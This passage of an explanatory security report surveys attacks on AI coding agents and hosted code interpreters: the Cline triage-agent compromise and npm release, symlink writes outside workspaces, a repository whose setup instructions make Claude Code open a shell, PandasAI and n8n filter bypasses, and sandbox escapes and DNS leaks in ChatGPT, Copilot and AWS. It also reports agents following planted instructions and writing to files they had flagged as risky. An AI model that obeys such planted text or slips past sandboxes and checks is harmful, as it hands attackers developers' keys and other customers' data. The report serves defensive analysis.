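Bargury also believes that the attacker was a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The same account had just tried a different attack on a test repository where New Relic, a software company, invited such attempts, and the altered Cline package did little harm. This evidence supports his view, but less strongly than his "high confidence" suggests. According to StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm for suspicious releases, version 2.3.0 came from Cline's own npm account, but anyone with the stolen token could have published it from there. The person who opened the issue in January may have published the package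 in February or passed the token to someone else.

### Eight hours on npm

The altered version appeared at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. By Rizwan's account, the package was identical to the previous release except for an install script added to its description file. The script installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as withdrawn seven minutes later. Cline's editor extensions were not affected.

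StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to The Hacker News (2026). The AI Incident Database's entry includes an estimate of about 90,000 downloads a week for the program, or around 4,300 in eight hours. The attacker therefore seems to have reached Cline's ordinary traffic without having to lure anyone. Some of those downloads would have come from automated builds, so the number of people affected was probably lower. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

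The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), rates the severity as low. Plate (2026), a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, also considers the impact low, since OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. Bargury objects that this kind of breach is as serious as a breach can be. The low rating is fair for what happened to users, but it understates the weakness of Cline's release process. The same install script could have copied each developer's keys, and only the attacker's choice of payload prevented it.

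Cline was also lucky with its extension. If the attacker took the npm token from the nightly workflows around the end of January, they could probably have taken the keys for the extension marketplaces too, and those keys worked until 9 February. Cline's audit found no unauthorised version of the extension in that period. Nobody has explained why an attacker with access to those keys would not have used them.

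StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the altered package at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. Earlier releases had come from an automated pipeline and carried a provenance attestation, a signed statement that links a package to the source code and workflow that produced it. Version 2.3.0 had no attestation and came from an ordinary user account. These warning signs were public almost at once, but the package stayed available for most of the next eight hours. A developer who waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided it, though waiting also delays urgent security fixes.

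### Which change would have broken the chain

Khan published recommendations along with his findings, and Cline announced its own changes after the attack.

| Change | Khan's advice | Cline's response | What an attacker could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the shell away from the triage agent | Yes, and file editing too | Removed the agent; any future automation will be read-only, with no shell | Influence Claude's replies to issues, or reach the cache from another vulnerable job |
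| Stop using the cache in jobs that hold publishing keys | Yes | Done | Run code in the triage job and take its key to Anthropic's service |
| Publish nightly versions under a separate name, with separate keys | Yes | Not among the announced changes | Attack the users of nightly versions |
| Abolish long-lived npm tokens | Not in his list | Done | Publish from inside a compromised release job |
| Test that a replaced key no longer works | Not in his list, though he warned Cline about its keys | Done | Use the stolen keys until 9 February |

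Removing the agent's shell access would have stopped the attack Khan described at the earliest point and barely affected the agent's work, since sorting bug reports only requires reading them, looking at the code and posting a reply. An agent restricted to those actions can still follow a malicious instruction in a title, but it cannot install a package.

If Cline could have made only one change, removing the cache from the release jobs would have been the better choice. It protects the publishing keys against every job that can write to the cache, whether or not the job involves a language model. That matters because it is still uncertain how the attacker got in, though the failures in the nightly job point to the cache. Khan says the change adds a few minutes of build time, and Cline could have made it without deciding how far to trust Claude.

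Cline's move away from long-lived tokens addresses a weakness that Khan's list leaves open. The company already had a safer method, trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a named workflow that proves its identity with short-lived credentials. Plate observes that the attacker bypassed it by using an old-style token that was still valid. Cline told Khan on 10 February that a maintainer had to approve production releases, but anyone with the token could also bypass that approval and publish from anywhere.

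Trusted publishing alone would not have been enough. An attacker who controlled the nightly job could presumably have published from inside it, and the altered package might then have carried a genuine attestation. An attestation identifies the workflow that built a package, so it would have correctly named Cline's workflow even though that workflow had run the wrong files. Cline also needed the cache change, and it made both changes.

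Cline's published list includes all of Khan's suggestions except separate keys for nightly releases. Separate keys would not have stopped the theft, but they would have limited the damage to people who had chosen to run test versions. The omission is defensible now that the release jobs no longer use the cache and the long-lived tokens have been abolished, but it would be harder to defend if someone found another way into the nightly build.

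Cline could delete its triage agent because people can sort bug reports themselves, but a coding agent on a developer's computer needs a shell to do its job, and attackers continue to exploit that access. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports a case from October 2026 in which attackers used an instruction file in a Downloads folder to try to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. Developers who use such agents can match Cline's cache change in practice by installing packages in an environment that holds no publishing keys and building releases from a fresh download instead of from files the agent could have changed.

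## A hostile repository and the edge of the workspace: the symbolic-link flaw of 2026

Cline's triage agent took instructions from one line of a stranger's text. A developer who clones an unfamiliar project and asks an agent to get it running exposes the agent to a whole folder of a stranger's files, on a computer that also holds the developer's keys and documents. Coding tools try to contain the risk by treating the project folder as a workspace. The agent may edit files inside it but is supposed to need permission for anything outside.

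In July 2026 the cloud security company Wiz reported that a project could make six popular coding tools write outside the workspace. The project could include a symbolic link that looked like an ordinary file in the workspace but pointed outside it, and the tools wrote to the link's target. Five of the six vendors fixed the problem or acknowledged the report. Anthropic replied that the case fell outside its threat model because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit.

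### Where a path leads

A symbolic link is a small file that holds the path of another file or folder. When a program opens the link, the kernel opens the target instead. Links have many legitimate uses, such as letting two projects share a folder of images without storing it twice.

Suppose Ana keeps a project in `/home/ana/shop` and her private notes in `/home/ana/notes`. The simplest way to enforce "write only inside the project" is to check the text of each path and allow a write only if the path begins with `/home/ana/shop/`. If the agent mixes up the folders and tries to save a list as `/home/ana/notes/list.txt`, the check blocks the write because the path doesn't begin that way.

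Now suppose the project contains a link named `docs` that leads to Ana's private notes. The agent saves the list as `/home/ana/shop/docs/list.txt`. The path begins with `/home/ana/shop/`, so the check allows the write, but the list ends up among the notes.

An agent that picks the wrong folder will normally name that folder, so comparing the text of paths catches most accidents. It misses one only when the path happens to go through a symbolic link, perhaps one that Ana made and forgot. An outsider who prepares the project doesn't need that coincidence, because they can supply both the link and the instructions that send the agent to it.

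A sound check uses the operating system to find where the path finally leads, applies the rule to that location, and refuses the write if the lookup fails. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, Cursor's editor did look up the final location, but if the lookup failed, it went back to the original path and wrote the file without asking the user. This fallback lets the agent keep working when a lookup fails by chance, but it also lets anyone who can make the lookup fail bypass the check.

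This type of flaw was not new in 2026. Wiz's *GhostApproval* lists earlier examples in package managers and container software, some dating from 2018.

### What Wiz found in six tools

Wiz's researchers first saw the problem on 10 February 2026, reported it to the six vendors between 12 February and 5 March, and published their findings on 8 July. In their tests, a hostile repository could make an agent alter files that control who can log in to the computer or what runs when a shell starts. An attacker could then run code with all the developer's permissions.

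The table gives the position on the day of publication. A CVE number is a public identifier for a known vulnerability.

| Tool | Wiz's rating | CVE number | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | High | CVE-2026-12958 | Fixed in version 1.69.0 of the language server, a background program its editor plugins share |
| Cursor | Critical | CVE-2026-50549 | Fixed in version 3.0 |
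| Google Antigravity | Critical | Pending | Fixed on 22 May |
| Augment | Critical | None listed | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Windsurf | Critical | None listed | Acknowledged, no fix yet |
| Claude Code | Disputed | None listed | Report rejected, though newer versions resolve links and warn the user |

The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) and ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* both report no sign that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack. An attack could have gone unnoticed, though, because the altered files lie outside the project and do not show up when a developer reviews the project's changes. In June, according to The Hacker News, a worm called Miasma used the same general approach, planting agent configuration files in a Microsoft repository so that its code would run when a developer opened the project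 in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response.

The tools differed in whether and when they consulted the user. Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity asked before writing but named the link instead of its destination. Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote the file first and then offered to undo the change. Augment neither asked first nor offered to undo the change. It also followed links when reading, and in one test it repeated a file of fake cloud credentials from outside the project.

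Applying an agent's edits immediately and letting the developer undo them is good enough for mistakes but not for attacks, because an attacker may use the access an edit gives them before the developer undoes it.

In Wiz's tests, the agents in Amazon Q, Augment and Claude Code all identified the file in their reasoning as a link or a configuration file, but Amazon Q and Augment wrote to it anyway. Such a warning in the reasoning protects the user only if the surrounding software acts on it. A simple check of the final path would have worked whether or not the model noticed the problem.

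Others besides Wiz found the pattern. The Hacker News reports that Adversa AI, another security company, had described it in May in six coding agents, including GitHub Copilot, Grok Build, Claude Code and Cursor. Cursor's advisory credits Cato AI Labs alongside Wiz. The shared credit may explain why the public accounts of the Cursor flaw differ slightly. Wiz describes a developer who clicks "Accept" on an edit, while NVD's entry describes a write that needs no approval. The second is worse, and GitHub assigned the flaw in that entry a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

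### What the user had agreed to

Wiz reported the Claude Code case on 14 February, and Anthropic closed the report the next day. Anthropic reasoned that Claude Code asks the user whether she trusts the folder before the session begins and asks again before making the edit, so the result is her responsibility if she says yes both times. Wiz answered that consent requires accurate information. The prompt named a harmless settings file in the project, but the edit changed a different file, so the user had never agreed to that change.

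Anthropic has a strong case about the folder. A developer who trusts a project usually lets the agent run its tests and build scripts, which can contain any code the project's owner chooses. An attacker who has persuaded her to trust a hostile project therefore has little need for a symbolic link. Every threat model leaves some responsibility to the user, and this has traditionally included deciding whose software to run.

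The argument is weaker for the second approval. Claude Code asks about individual edits because trusting the folder does not authorize everything, and Anthropic's documentation explained the limits to users. A copy from September 2025 described write operations as "strictly confined to the project scope, creating a clear security boundary". A user who had read this could reasonably assume that an edit to a file in the project would stay in the project.

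Anthropic had accepted a similar complaint before. Vulners' *Claude Code Vulnerable to Arbitrary Code Execution Due to Insufficient Startup Warning* describes a prompt that asked users whether they trusted a folder but did not properly explain that a yes would let Claude Code execute files there without further confirmation. The fault lay in this omission, although the user had agreed in that case too.

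A second precedent, CVE-2025-59829, gives Wiz's case less support. According to the security company Miggo, Claude Code failed to account for symbolic links when it checked its deny rules, the list of things a user has forbidden. Anthropic patched that flaw. But a deny rule is an explicit refusal, and in the GhostApproval case the user had said yes, so Anthropic could treat the two differently without contradicting itself.

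AWS, by contrast, fixed a flaw and gave it a CVE number even though it required the user to trust the workspace when prompted. The flaw let a project's configuration files run commands automatically. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) covers it together with the link flaw.

Wiz says it has no definitive answer to the design question, but notes that "the majority of vendors" treated the matter as a vulnerability and fixed it. Wiz's table lists only three of the six as having done so at publication, and the number of vendors would not settle the question anyway. A better reason to side with Wiz about the prompt is that the tool can easily show the real destination. It can find the destination with an ordinary request to the operating system, and in the Claude Code test the model had already worked it out. Asking the user to detect the substitution gives the job to the person with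 the least information. None of this refutes Anthropic's other point, that a hostile project remains dangerous once someone trusts it.

In practice the two sides have moved closer than their argument suggests. Wiz reports that Claude Code 2.1.173 and later versions resolve symbolic links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that it had first added the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before it received Wiz's report, as part of its own security work. However, Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected. Neither company explains the discrepancy, but the early warning may not have covered every case Wiz tried. ITPro dates the warning to around the time Wiz revealed its findings, which does not fit Anthropic's account.

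Anthropic's description of the boundary has changed as well. The exception for writes that the user explicitly permits was missing in September 2025 but had appeared by June 2026. By August, Anthropic said that in manual mode Claude Code asks before its file-reading tools go outside the folder, while in auto mode it reads such files without asking. In another version, Anthropic says the boundary "is a permission prompt". That wording is less reassuring than "a clear security boundary" but describes the tool more accurately.

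An approval prompt protects users only if they read it, and Claude Code's users approve nearly all of theirs. Wiz recommends that tools show the real destination of a write, warn clearly when it is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user has agreed. A warning that appears only for writes outside the project should be rare enough for people to read, but it still relies on a tired developer recognising the name of a system file.

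Running the whole agent in a container that can see only the project folder removes that reliance. A link stores a path, and inside the container that path leads to the container's own files, so the developer's startup file is out of reach. The limit has to cover every step that writes files. According to NVD, Cursor already ran the agent's terminal commands in a sandbox by default, but the flaw was in a separate step that saved files, and an attacker could have used it to disable the sandbox for later commands. An operating-system rule that covers both steps applies to the file the kernel opens, whatever name the project gives it. Files also leave the container when the work is done, and *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports other research from 2026 that found trusted programs outside a sandbox acting on files an agent had written inside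 it.

### A project with no malicious code in it

Two weeks before Wiz's report, Mozilla's 0DIN programme published a demonstration that correct path checks would not have affected. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked whether someone who controlled only a public repository could run code on the computer of anyone who opened it with Claude Code, without putting any malicious code in the repository.

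Their developer asked Claude Code only to get a freshly cloned project running. The project produced a routine error message that gave a setup command as the fix. Claude ran the command, which started the self-downloading attack mentioned in connection with Cline. The attack gave the researchers control of a shell with the developer's permissions, while the terminal showed an ordinary, successful setup.

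The agent never had to write outside the workspace, and an approval prompt for the setup command would have been accurate but nearly useless. In Wiz's case, the tool could have found the fact missing from the prompt and shown it. Here, that fact was in a record on the internet that the attacker could change at any time without touching the repository, so even a reviewer who had read every file could not know what the project would do the next day.

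According to Hall and Engelbrecht, the difficulty arises because nobody examines the pieces together. A scanner that reads the repository finds a script looking up a setting. A network monitor records a lookup in the domain name system, the internet's address directory, which computers consult constantly. The agent has a setup step it already has permission to run.

The claim that no scanner would ever catch the attack and no human reviewer would ever see it is too strong. Anyone could read the line that fetched some text and executed it, and a strict reviewer could reject a project for that line alone. So "no malicious code" is accurate only if a script that runs whatever a stranger sends it counts as harmless.

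Hall and Engelbrecht do not say how many times they tried the attack or how often Claude complied, so their demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. It also depends on the developer having already let Claude run commands. In manual mode, Claude Code would normally have asked the developer before running the setup command, although she would have had little reason to refuse a step in the project's own instructions.

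It supports Anthropic's view of trusted folders, since a hostile project got its code running without any flaw in how the tool handled files. But that means a developer has to make a very large decision about trust with a single click at startup. She has usually cloned the project to find out whether it is any good, so she has hardly any basis for trusting it yet.

A sandbox can help even if nobody answers the question correctly. Claude Code's own sandbox is off unless the user turns it on. If it had been on and had allowed connections only to approved addresses, it should have blocked the connection that gave the researchers their shell, even if it let through the lookup that delivered the instruction. The other safeguard is to keep few secrets in the developer's environment. Hall and Engelbrecht list keys for Anthropic, Amazon and GitHub among the secrets an attacker could collect there,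 and the project needed none of them to start.

They advise developers to treat setup instructions in unfamiliar repositories as untrusted code, whatever the agent recommends. Few people will do this by reading the instructions, since they hand setup to an agent largely to avoid reading them. As with installing packages, it is easier to run the first setup in an environment that holds no keys, and to move the project to one's own machine only after deciding to rely on it.

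## Users who attack the service that runs their code: an analytics library and ChatGPT's interpreter

In the cases so far, the user was someone to protect. When a company runs code for the public, the user may be an attacker, because anyone with an account can type a request that a model turns into a program and the company's machines then run.

A hostile user writes the whole prompt, sees the result and can immediately try new wording, unlike an attacker who plants instructions in a repository and waits for an agent to read them. *How we Rooted Copilot* (Bernard, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Copilot ran system commands on request most of the time, occasionally refused, and became more compliant as a session went on. Asking the user for approval does not help, because the user is the attacker.

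A hostile user may also be able to practise on a separate copy of the service. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (2026) describes how a researcher found that Copilot's code interpreter, which runs model-written programs, used a product that anyone can rent from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The researcher rented a copy and continued the work there with ordinary scripts, without having to persuade a chatbot to run them.

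The harm a hostile user can do depends on what her program shares with other customers' programs. If it runs alone in a sandbox that holds no secrets, she can do little except spoil her own session. If it shares a machine, a cache or a database password with them, she may be able to reach other customers' data.

### A question about sales

PandasAI is an open-source Python library that lets people ask questions about their data in ordinary language. If a user asks which five countries had the highest sales, the library sends the question to a language model, receives a Python program and runs it. In the versions discussed here, the program ran inside the application that called the library, so it could access whatever the application could.

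NVIDIA's AI red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, examined the PandasAI library while reviewing one of the company's internal analytics tools. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how a user could run any command on the machine by typing a suitable question. CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025) identifies the flaw as CVE-2024-12366 and lists versions 2.4.3 and earlier as affected.

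The library blocked certain imports, kept lists of what a program could use and tried to catch manipulative prompts. An attacker therefore had to get the model to return her code and then get that code past the filter. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the attacker told the model that the work was already done and asked it to return a finished snippet.

In another test, NVIDIA replaced the language model with a stand-in that returned the same hostile program for every prompt, then asked the innocent question about sales by country. This tested the filter alone. A more careful model would make the hostile program harder to obtain, but the filter would still let it through.

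### Why filtering the code failed

The filter checked each program before it ran and blocked anything on its list of dangerous operations. The hostile programs bypassed it in more than one way.

The attackers used an approved library to reach an unapproved one. A data library has to open files, so it loads the Python module that deals with the operating system. The filter stopped a program from importing that module directly, but the program could use the copy that the approved library had already loaded. Banning every library that loads the module would leave very few for data analysis.

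They also disguised what they were doing. A program can assemble a forbidden name from numbers or encoded text while it runs, so the name never appears in the text that the filter reads. One of NVIDIA's examples added a name to the list of permitted names and then used that name. The list was apparently in the same process as the program, so the program could change it.

A hostile user, unlike a model that makes a mistake, looks for whatever the author of the list forgot, and she learns something from each refusal about what the list covers.

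n8n, a platform for automating office work, shows how quickly this can happen. Its users write short JavaScript expressions that run on the server, so no model stands between the attacker and the filter. The filter was elaborate. It broke each expression into its grammatical parts, blocked dangerous ones and rewrote others. Cohen (2026), in *n8n Sandbox Escape*, recounts how researchers at Pillar Security got past it by putting a forbidden name in a different kind of quotation mark. They reported this on 21 December 2025 and n8n released a fix on 23 December. The next day they achieved the same effect with a function call, which the filter did not examine.

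n8n fixed the second bypass in version 2.4.0, released in January 2026, but more trouble followed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Zero-Click Flaw in n8n Allows Full Server Compromise* reports a later flaw through which a stranger without an account could run commands by typing into a public contact form.

These failures involve filters on a full programming language. A service whose users only need totals and averages could accept a much smaller language that has no way to name a file or start a program. That restriction would be far easier to enforce, but users would lose most of the flexibility that makes generated Python useful.

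Filters on full Python can still help an agent correct honest mistakes. The software company Pigment (2026) describes an execution tool whose checks were only advisory. When a check failed, the agent received a message explaining what was unsafe. It would have been unwise to rely on these checks to stop an attacker, because Pigment allowed numpy and pandas, the data libraries in NVIDIA's examples.

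### What the maintainers changed

OSV's *Code execution in pandasai* (2026) describes a flaw in PandasAI versions up to 1.5.17, in which a table containing an English description of a program could lead the library to write and run that program. According to the entry, the maintainers had already tried to restrict the execution of generated code in response to an earlier flaw.

NVIDIA reported its findings in June 2024, and in July the maintainers released changes that dealt with its first example. In November NVIDIA sent them another example that still worked. CERT assigned the CVE number in February 2025.

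By then the maintainers had added three security features. Developers could choose standard, advanced or no security checks. The Advanced Security Agent, which PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* describes as a beta feature, used a language model to judge whether a question could produce malicious code. Developers could also install an extension that ran the generated code in a container.

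NVIDIA believes the model-based check can be bypassed, and Rubrik's work on Copilot supports this. Copilot refused to run code that listed the programs on its machine, but ran the same code when the researcher hid it inside what looked like a performance test. In rare cases Copilot unpacked the hidden code, read it and refused to run it, but a hostile user can try again after a refusal.

The container is the important change because it limits the program even if nobody has recognised it as hostile. PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* says the container runs offline, with limited resources and restricted file access. NVIDIA rates the risk as high when the code runs without a sandbox, medium in a container on the application's own machine, and low on a separate machine.

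None of these arrangements protects the data the application gives the program. If the application loads every customer's sales into the container, a hostile user can ask for all of them and read the answer. The application has to select the rows she is entitled to see before the generated code runs.

PandasAI's container also protects only those who turn it on. Eric-b (2026), in *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)*, reports that version 3.0 removed the old import checks as part of a move towards containers, but left the container off by default. A developer who upgraded without reading about the change could therefore have had less protection than before. The vendor did not respond to the report, according to *CVE-2026-4998* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute.

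Replacing an unreliable filter with a container is a good idea, but the library leaves the container off by default. That is tolerable for an analyst who questions her own spreadsheet on her own laptop, since she can already run any program there. Behind a public chatbot, the same default may give every visitor control of the server. The library cannot detect which case applies, so developers should have to turn the container off deliberately. OpenAI's human-eval did roughly this by shipping with execution disabled.

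### What can persist in a ChatGPT session

ChatGPT's data analysis tool started with stronger protections. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities*, a study by Park for the security company Trend Micro, reports that each conversation that needs to run code or open a file gets its own container. The container had no internet access at the time of the study. User code ran under an ordinary account, and only the administrator account, root, could open the folder of the web program that connected the container to the rest of ChatGPT. When the session ended, the service stopped all programs in the container and reset the environment.

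Within a session, however, a program could keep running after ChatGPT had answered the original request. Park shows how an attacker could use this against another user. A document containing hidden instructions leads ChatGPT to save a small program and start it in the background. The program watches the upload folder, and when the user later adds a Word or Excel file, it replaces every link in the file with the attacker's address. The user downloads the finished file, which otherwise looks normal, and may send it to colleagues.

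Park demonstrates the altered links in a Word file, but assumes that the hidden instructions reach ChatGPT and that it follows them. The demonstration is therefore good evidence for the effect on later files, but it doesn't establish how likely a planted document is to start the process. Park says sessions can last several hours, which gives the program time to alter many files.

Blocking internet access does not stop this attack, because the user carries the altered file out herself. Park recommends disabling background programs or limiting what they can do. Starting a new container for each uploaded document would also work, but users often want to combine several files in one analysis. A service could instead keep the files and stop every program between requests, but this would lose intermediate results held in memory.

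The study also reports an Excel file that made ChatGPT display a generic error in June 2024. By December, the service handled the same file properly. Park treats this as a vulnerability that OpenAI had patched and suggests it might have led to data theft, but shows only the error message. According to Park's reconstruction, an unexpected reply from the container caused an error on a server outside it. A hostile user controls much of what the container sends back, so the service has to check those replies as carefully as it checks uploads.

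### Harm to another customer without leaving the container

The network restriction that Park described was incomplete. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container could still look up internet addresses through the domain name system (DNS). An attacker could hide data in the names the container looked up and return commands in the answers. OpenAI said it had already found the underlying problem, and it completed a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the leak maliciously.

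In the simplest version, a user pastes in a malicious prompt and leaks her own conversation. Check Point also built a custom GPT and presented it as a personal doctor. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT with added instructions that one customer writes and others can use. When a test user uploaded lab results and described symptoms, the GPT sent the patient's name and its medical assessment to the researchers' server.

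A custom GPT's creator normally cannot see other people's conversations with it. In this attack, the creator could obtain users' data without entering their containers, because the hostile instructions were already running in each victim's session. The service therefore had to block the route out of each container as well as keep the containers separate.

### From the container to the machine beneath it

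An attacker who has taken over her own container usually still needs to break out to the host to reach other customers' containers. In April 2025 Bernard found a way to become root in Copilot's container and concluded that this had gained "Absolutely nothing!" There were no interesting files, and a breakout to the host looked impossible because Microsoft had patched every known method. Microsoft fixed the root flaw and rated it moderate, which seems right.

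Less than a year later, Rubrik did escape from what appears to be the same kind of container. On 10 February 2026 it reported two flaws to Microsoft. One gave the attacker root inside the container. The other let the attacker run commands as root on the host, because a service running there accepted requests from inside the container without checking who had sent them.

The researcher then looked for other customers' containers but could not reach any. Rubrik says that Azure's isolation held and that its container was alone on the machine. This is good evidence for giving each customer a separate physical or virtual machine, because that separation still protected other customers after the container had failed as a barrier.

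It did not protect a user whose own session had been compromised. The container had no internet access, but the host did. Rubrik's planted document could use the host's connection to let an outsider send prompts to the victim's Copilot, which had access to her mail, files and calendar, and read the replies. Rubrik recorded its final demonstration after Microsoft had fixed the flaws, so it simulated the internet connection and ran the other steps for real.

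Microsoft fixed the root flaw on 19 March and the escape in mid-April. It assigned the escape CVE-2026-32193, with a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, and paid a $48,000 reward. The vulnerable host service ran under Copilot and other Azure products, including Azure Container Apps.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48499* (2026) describes a flaw in Activepieces, another automation platform, that let one customer read and change other customers' stored code on the same machine. The altered code would run the next time the victim used it. As in Cline's release process, separate jobs shared stored files. Activepieces fixed the flaw in version 0.84.0.

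The evidence about n8n's hosted service is weaker. Cohen writes that one malicious user could "potentially" reach all other customers' data. The researchers ran commands on the service and found internal services, including one that managed secrets, but they do not show that they opened another customer's records. n8n confirmed that the flaw affected its cloud service and replaced secrets after the first report.

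### An isolated program with the wrong credentials

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a code interpreter that other companies can build into their chatbots. It runs the code in microVMs, and the security company BeyondTrust (2026) praises their isolation and does not claim to have broken it. BeyondTrust instead got around the interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode, which AWS had advertised as complete isolation. The mode still allowed DNS lookups, as ChatGPT's interpreter did, and BeyondTrust used them to control the interpreter remotely.

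The interpreter also has an AWS role, a set of permissions that lets its code use other AWS services. BeyondTrust found that the default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read every stored file and every managed secret in the company's account. In a test account with invented records, its researchers used the interpreter's role to copy customer details, payment keys and revenue figures.

Blocking DNS would protect a company from an outsider who plants instructions in a spreadsheet and needs DNS to receive the stolen data. A hostile user of the chatbot may not need DNS, because the program's output appears in her conversation. If the interpreter's role can read other users' files and works from inside the microVM, she could see their contents even if the microVM has no network connection. The company has to give the interpreter a role that can read only the current user's data.

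AWS took seven months to fix the network problem. BeyondTrust reported it on 1 September 2025, and AWS deployed a patch on 1 November but withdrew it soon afterwards. In December AWS decided to change its documentation instead, arguing that the service was working as expected because the interpreter needed DNS to reach Amazon's file storage. That constraint was real, but it did not justify describing the mode as complete isolation. BeyondTrust published its findings on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the route a month later.

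### Which controls a single-user tool can omit

A coding agent on one person's computer has no other customers to protect, so its designers can leave out some of the controls that a shared service needs.

| Control | Why a shared service needs it | Can a single-user tool omit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate environment for each customer | One customer's program could read or change another's files | Yes, though an unfamiliar project should still run apart from the user's other work |
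| Fresh state for each session | Leftover programs and files could affect the next customer | Usually, if the user can inspect and delete what remains |
| No shared secrets | One stolen key could open every customer's data | No, because planted instructions and malicious packages can steal the user's keys |
| Usage limits for each account | One customer could consume computing power that others need or the company pays for | Yes, but limits on each program still catch runaway code |

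A service that runs customers' programs in separate environments must also separate their storage, which Activepieces failed to do. Shared copies of common libraries are much safer if customer programs can read them but not change them.

Starting each session with fresh state also makes an attack easier to contain. According to SecureWorld's *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor*, hosted sandboxes are usually short-lived and start clean so that one session cannot contaminate another. This would be a nuisance on a personal machine, where a developer wants to keep her project and installed libraries between sessions. Docker's sandbox for coding agents can therefore work directly on the user's project folder and keep a store of agent skills between sessions. This is reasonable for one person, but an injected instruction that reaches the store can also persist into later sessions.

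Docker gives each sandbox its own kernel, even though only one person uses it. It lets the agent use the user's key without seeing it, as does the key vault that Vyskočil and colleagues built, so the key can still be misused during the session.

A hosted service needs to limit usage by account as well as by program. A hostile user whose program reaches its time limit can start another, or run hundreds at once. Park recommends tracking activity and failures by account, which could also reveal someone who keeps testing the sandbox. An attacker can open more accounts, so the service may also need to limit new accounts.

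These omissions are acceptable only while the tool stays on one person's computer. If a company puts the same agent behind a web page, strangers may gain access to its saved files, and anyone who can write a persuasive prompt may be able to use its stored keys. The company has to add the missing controls before it admits outside users.

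## Packages that models invent and attackers register

Unlike a hostile user, who needs an account on the service she attacks, a supply-chain attacker may need no contact with the victim, only a package that the victim's agent will install. Language models make this easier because they sometimes invent package names, which an attacker can register if nobody has taken them.

Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* gives an ordinary example from 2025. A model wrote a web program that crashed, then recommended fixing it by installing `starlette-reverse-proxy` from PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages. The installation failed because no such package existed. If an attacker had already registered the name, the same command would have installed the attacker's package, which could have taken over the machine.

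Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting. The model invents the package name whether or not there is an attacker, and the result depends on who registered that name first. A slopsquatter therefore does not have to put an instruction where the agent will read it, as the attacker in the Cline case did.

### Why repetition matters more than the average

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large study of invented packages in *We Have a Package for You!* They gave 16 models programming questions, some from Stack Overflow and others written by a model from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, and 19.7 percent of the packages they recommended did not exist. Commercial models averaged 5.2 percent and open-source models 21.7 percent, though all 16 models are now old.

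The samples contained 205,474 distinct invented names. The attack is harder than that number suggests, because an attacker has to register a name before a victim's model produces it. A name that a model invents only once is almost useless to the attacker.

A model that rarely invents packages can be more useful to an attacker than one that often does, if it repeats the same name. Suppose a thousand developers ask each of two models for the same kind of program. The first model invents a package for 200 of them, with a different name each time, so the attacker would need 200 registrations to catch them all and could not know the names in advance. The second invents a package for only ten of them but always uses the same name, so one free registration could reach all ten.

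Spracklen's team therefore took prompts that had produced invented names and reran them ten times each. Of the names they re-tested, 43 percent came back every time. An attacker can run the same test, since the study assumes only that the attacker can use the same models as the victims. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which Lanyado published a package under a name that a model had invented. People downloaded the package, and other software came to depend on it.

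### Newer models still invent some of the same names

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) put the same questions to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the packages mentioned did not exist, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. DeepSeek's open model, at 4.8 percent, fell within the range of the closed ones, although smaller open models may still invent packages more often. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the questions have been public since January 2025 and the models may have trained on them.

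The five models had 104 invented names in common. An attacker who registered one of these could attack users of several companies' models. Attackers cannot register some of the names, because they belong to an organisation's reserved group on npm or because PyPI prohibits them. An earlier version of the study reported 127 shared names, a figure that still circulates. That figure included import names that the models had used correctly. A program loads a library by its import name, which can differ from the name of the package that installs it.

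Churilov also checked whether anyone had registered the invented names. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names (1.1 percent) had been taken. One of the new packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who reserved the names. An accidental leak of the list of shared names caused no detectable rush to register them, but the comparison was so small that it could have detected only a large effect. So attackers could exploit far more of these names than they seem to have exploited so far. Finding the names is not much of an obstacle, since Churilov estimates the cost of querying all five models at $1,160.

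The models Churilov tested could not look anything up, but a coding agent may search the web or the registry before it installs a package. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, collected the install commands that his own agents had proposed in ordinary use during August 2026. They named 34 distinct packages, and only one was missing from the registries, a program of his own that he had never published. One developer's month is too small a sample to reveal much about rare errors, but it suggests that his agents were not inventing a fifth of their packages.

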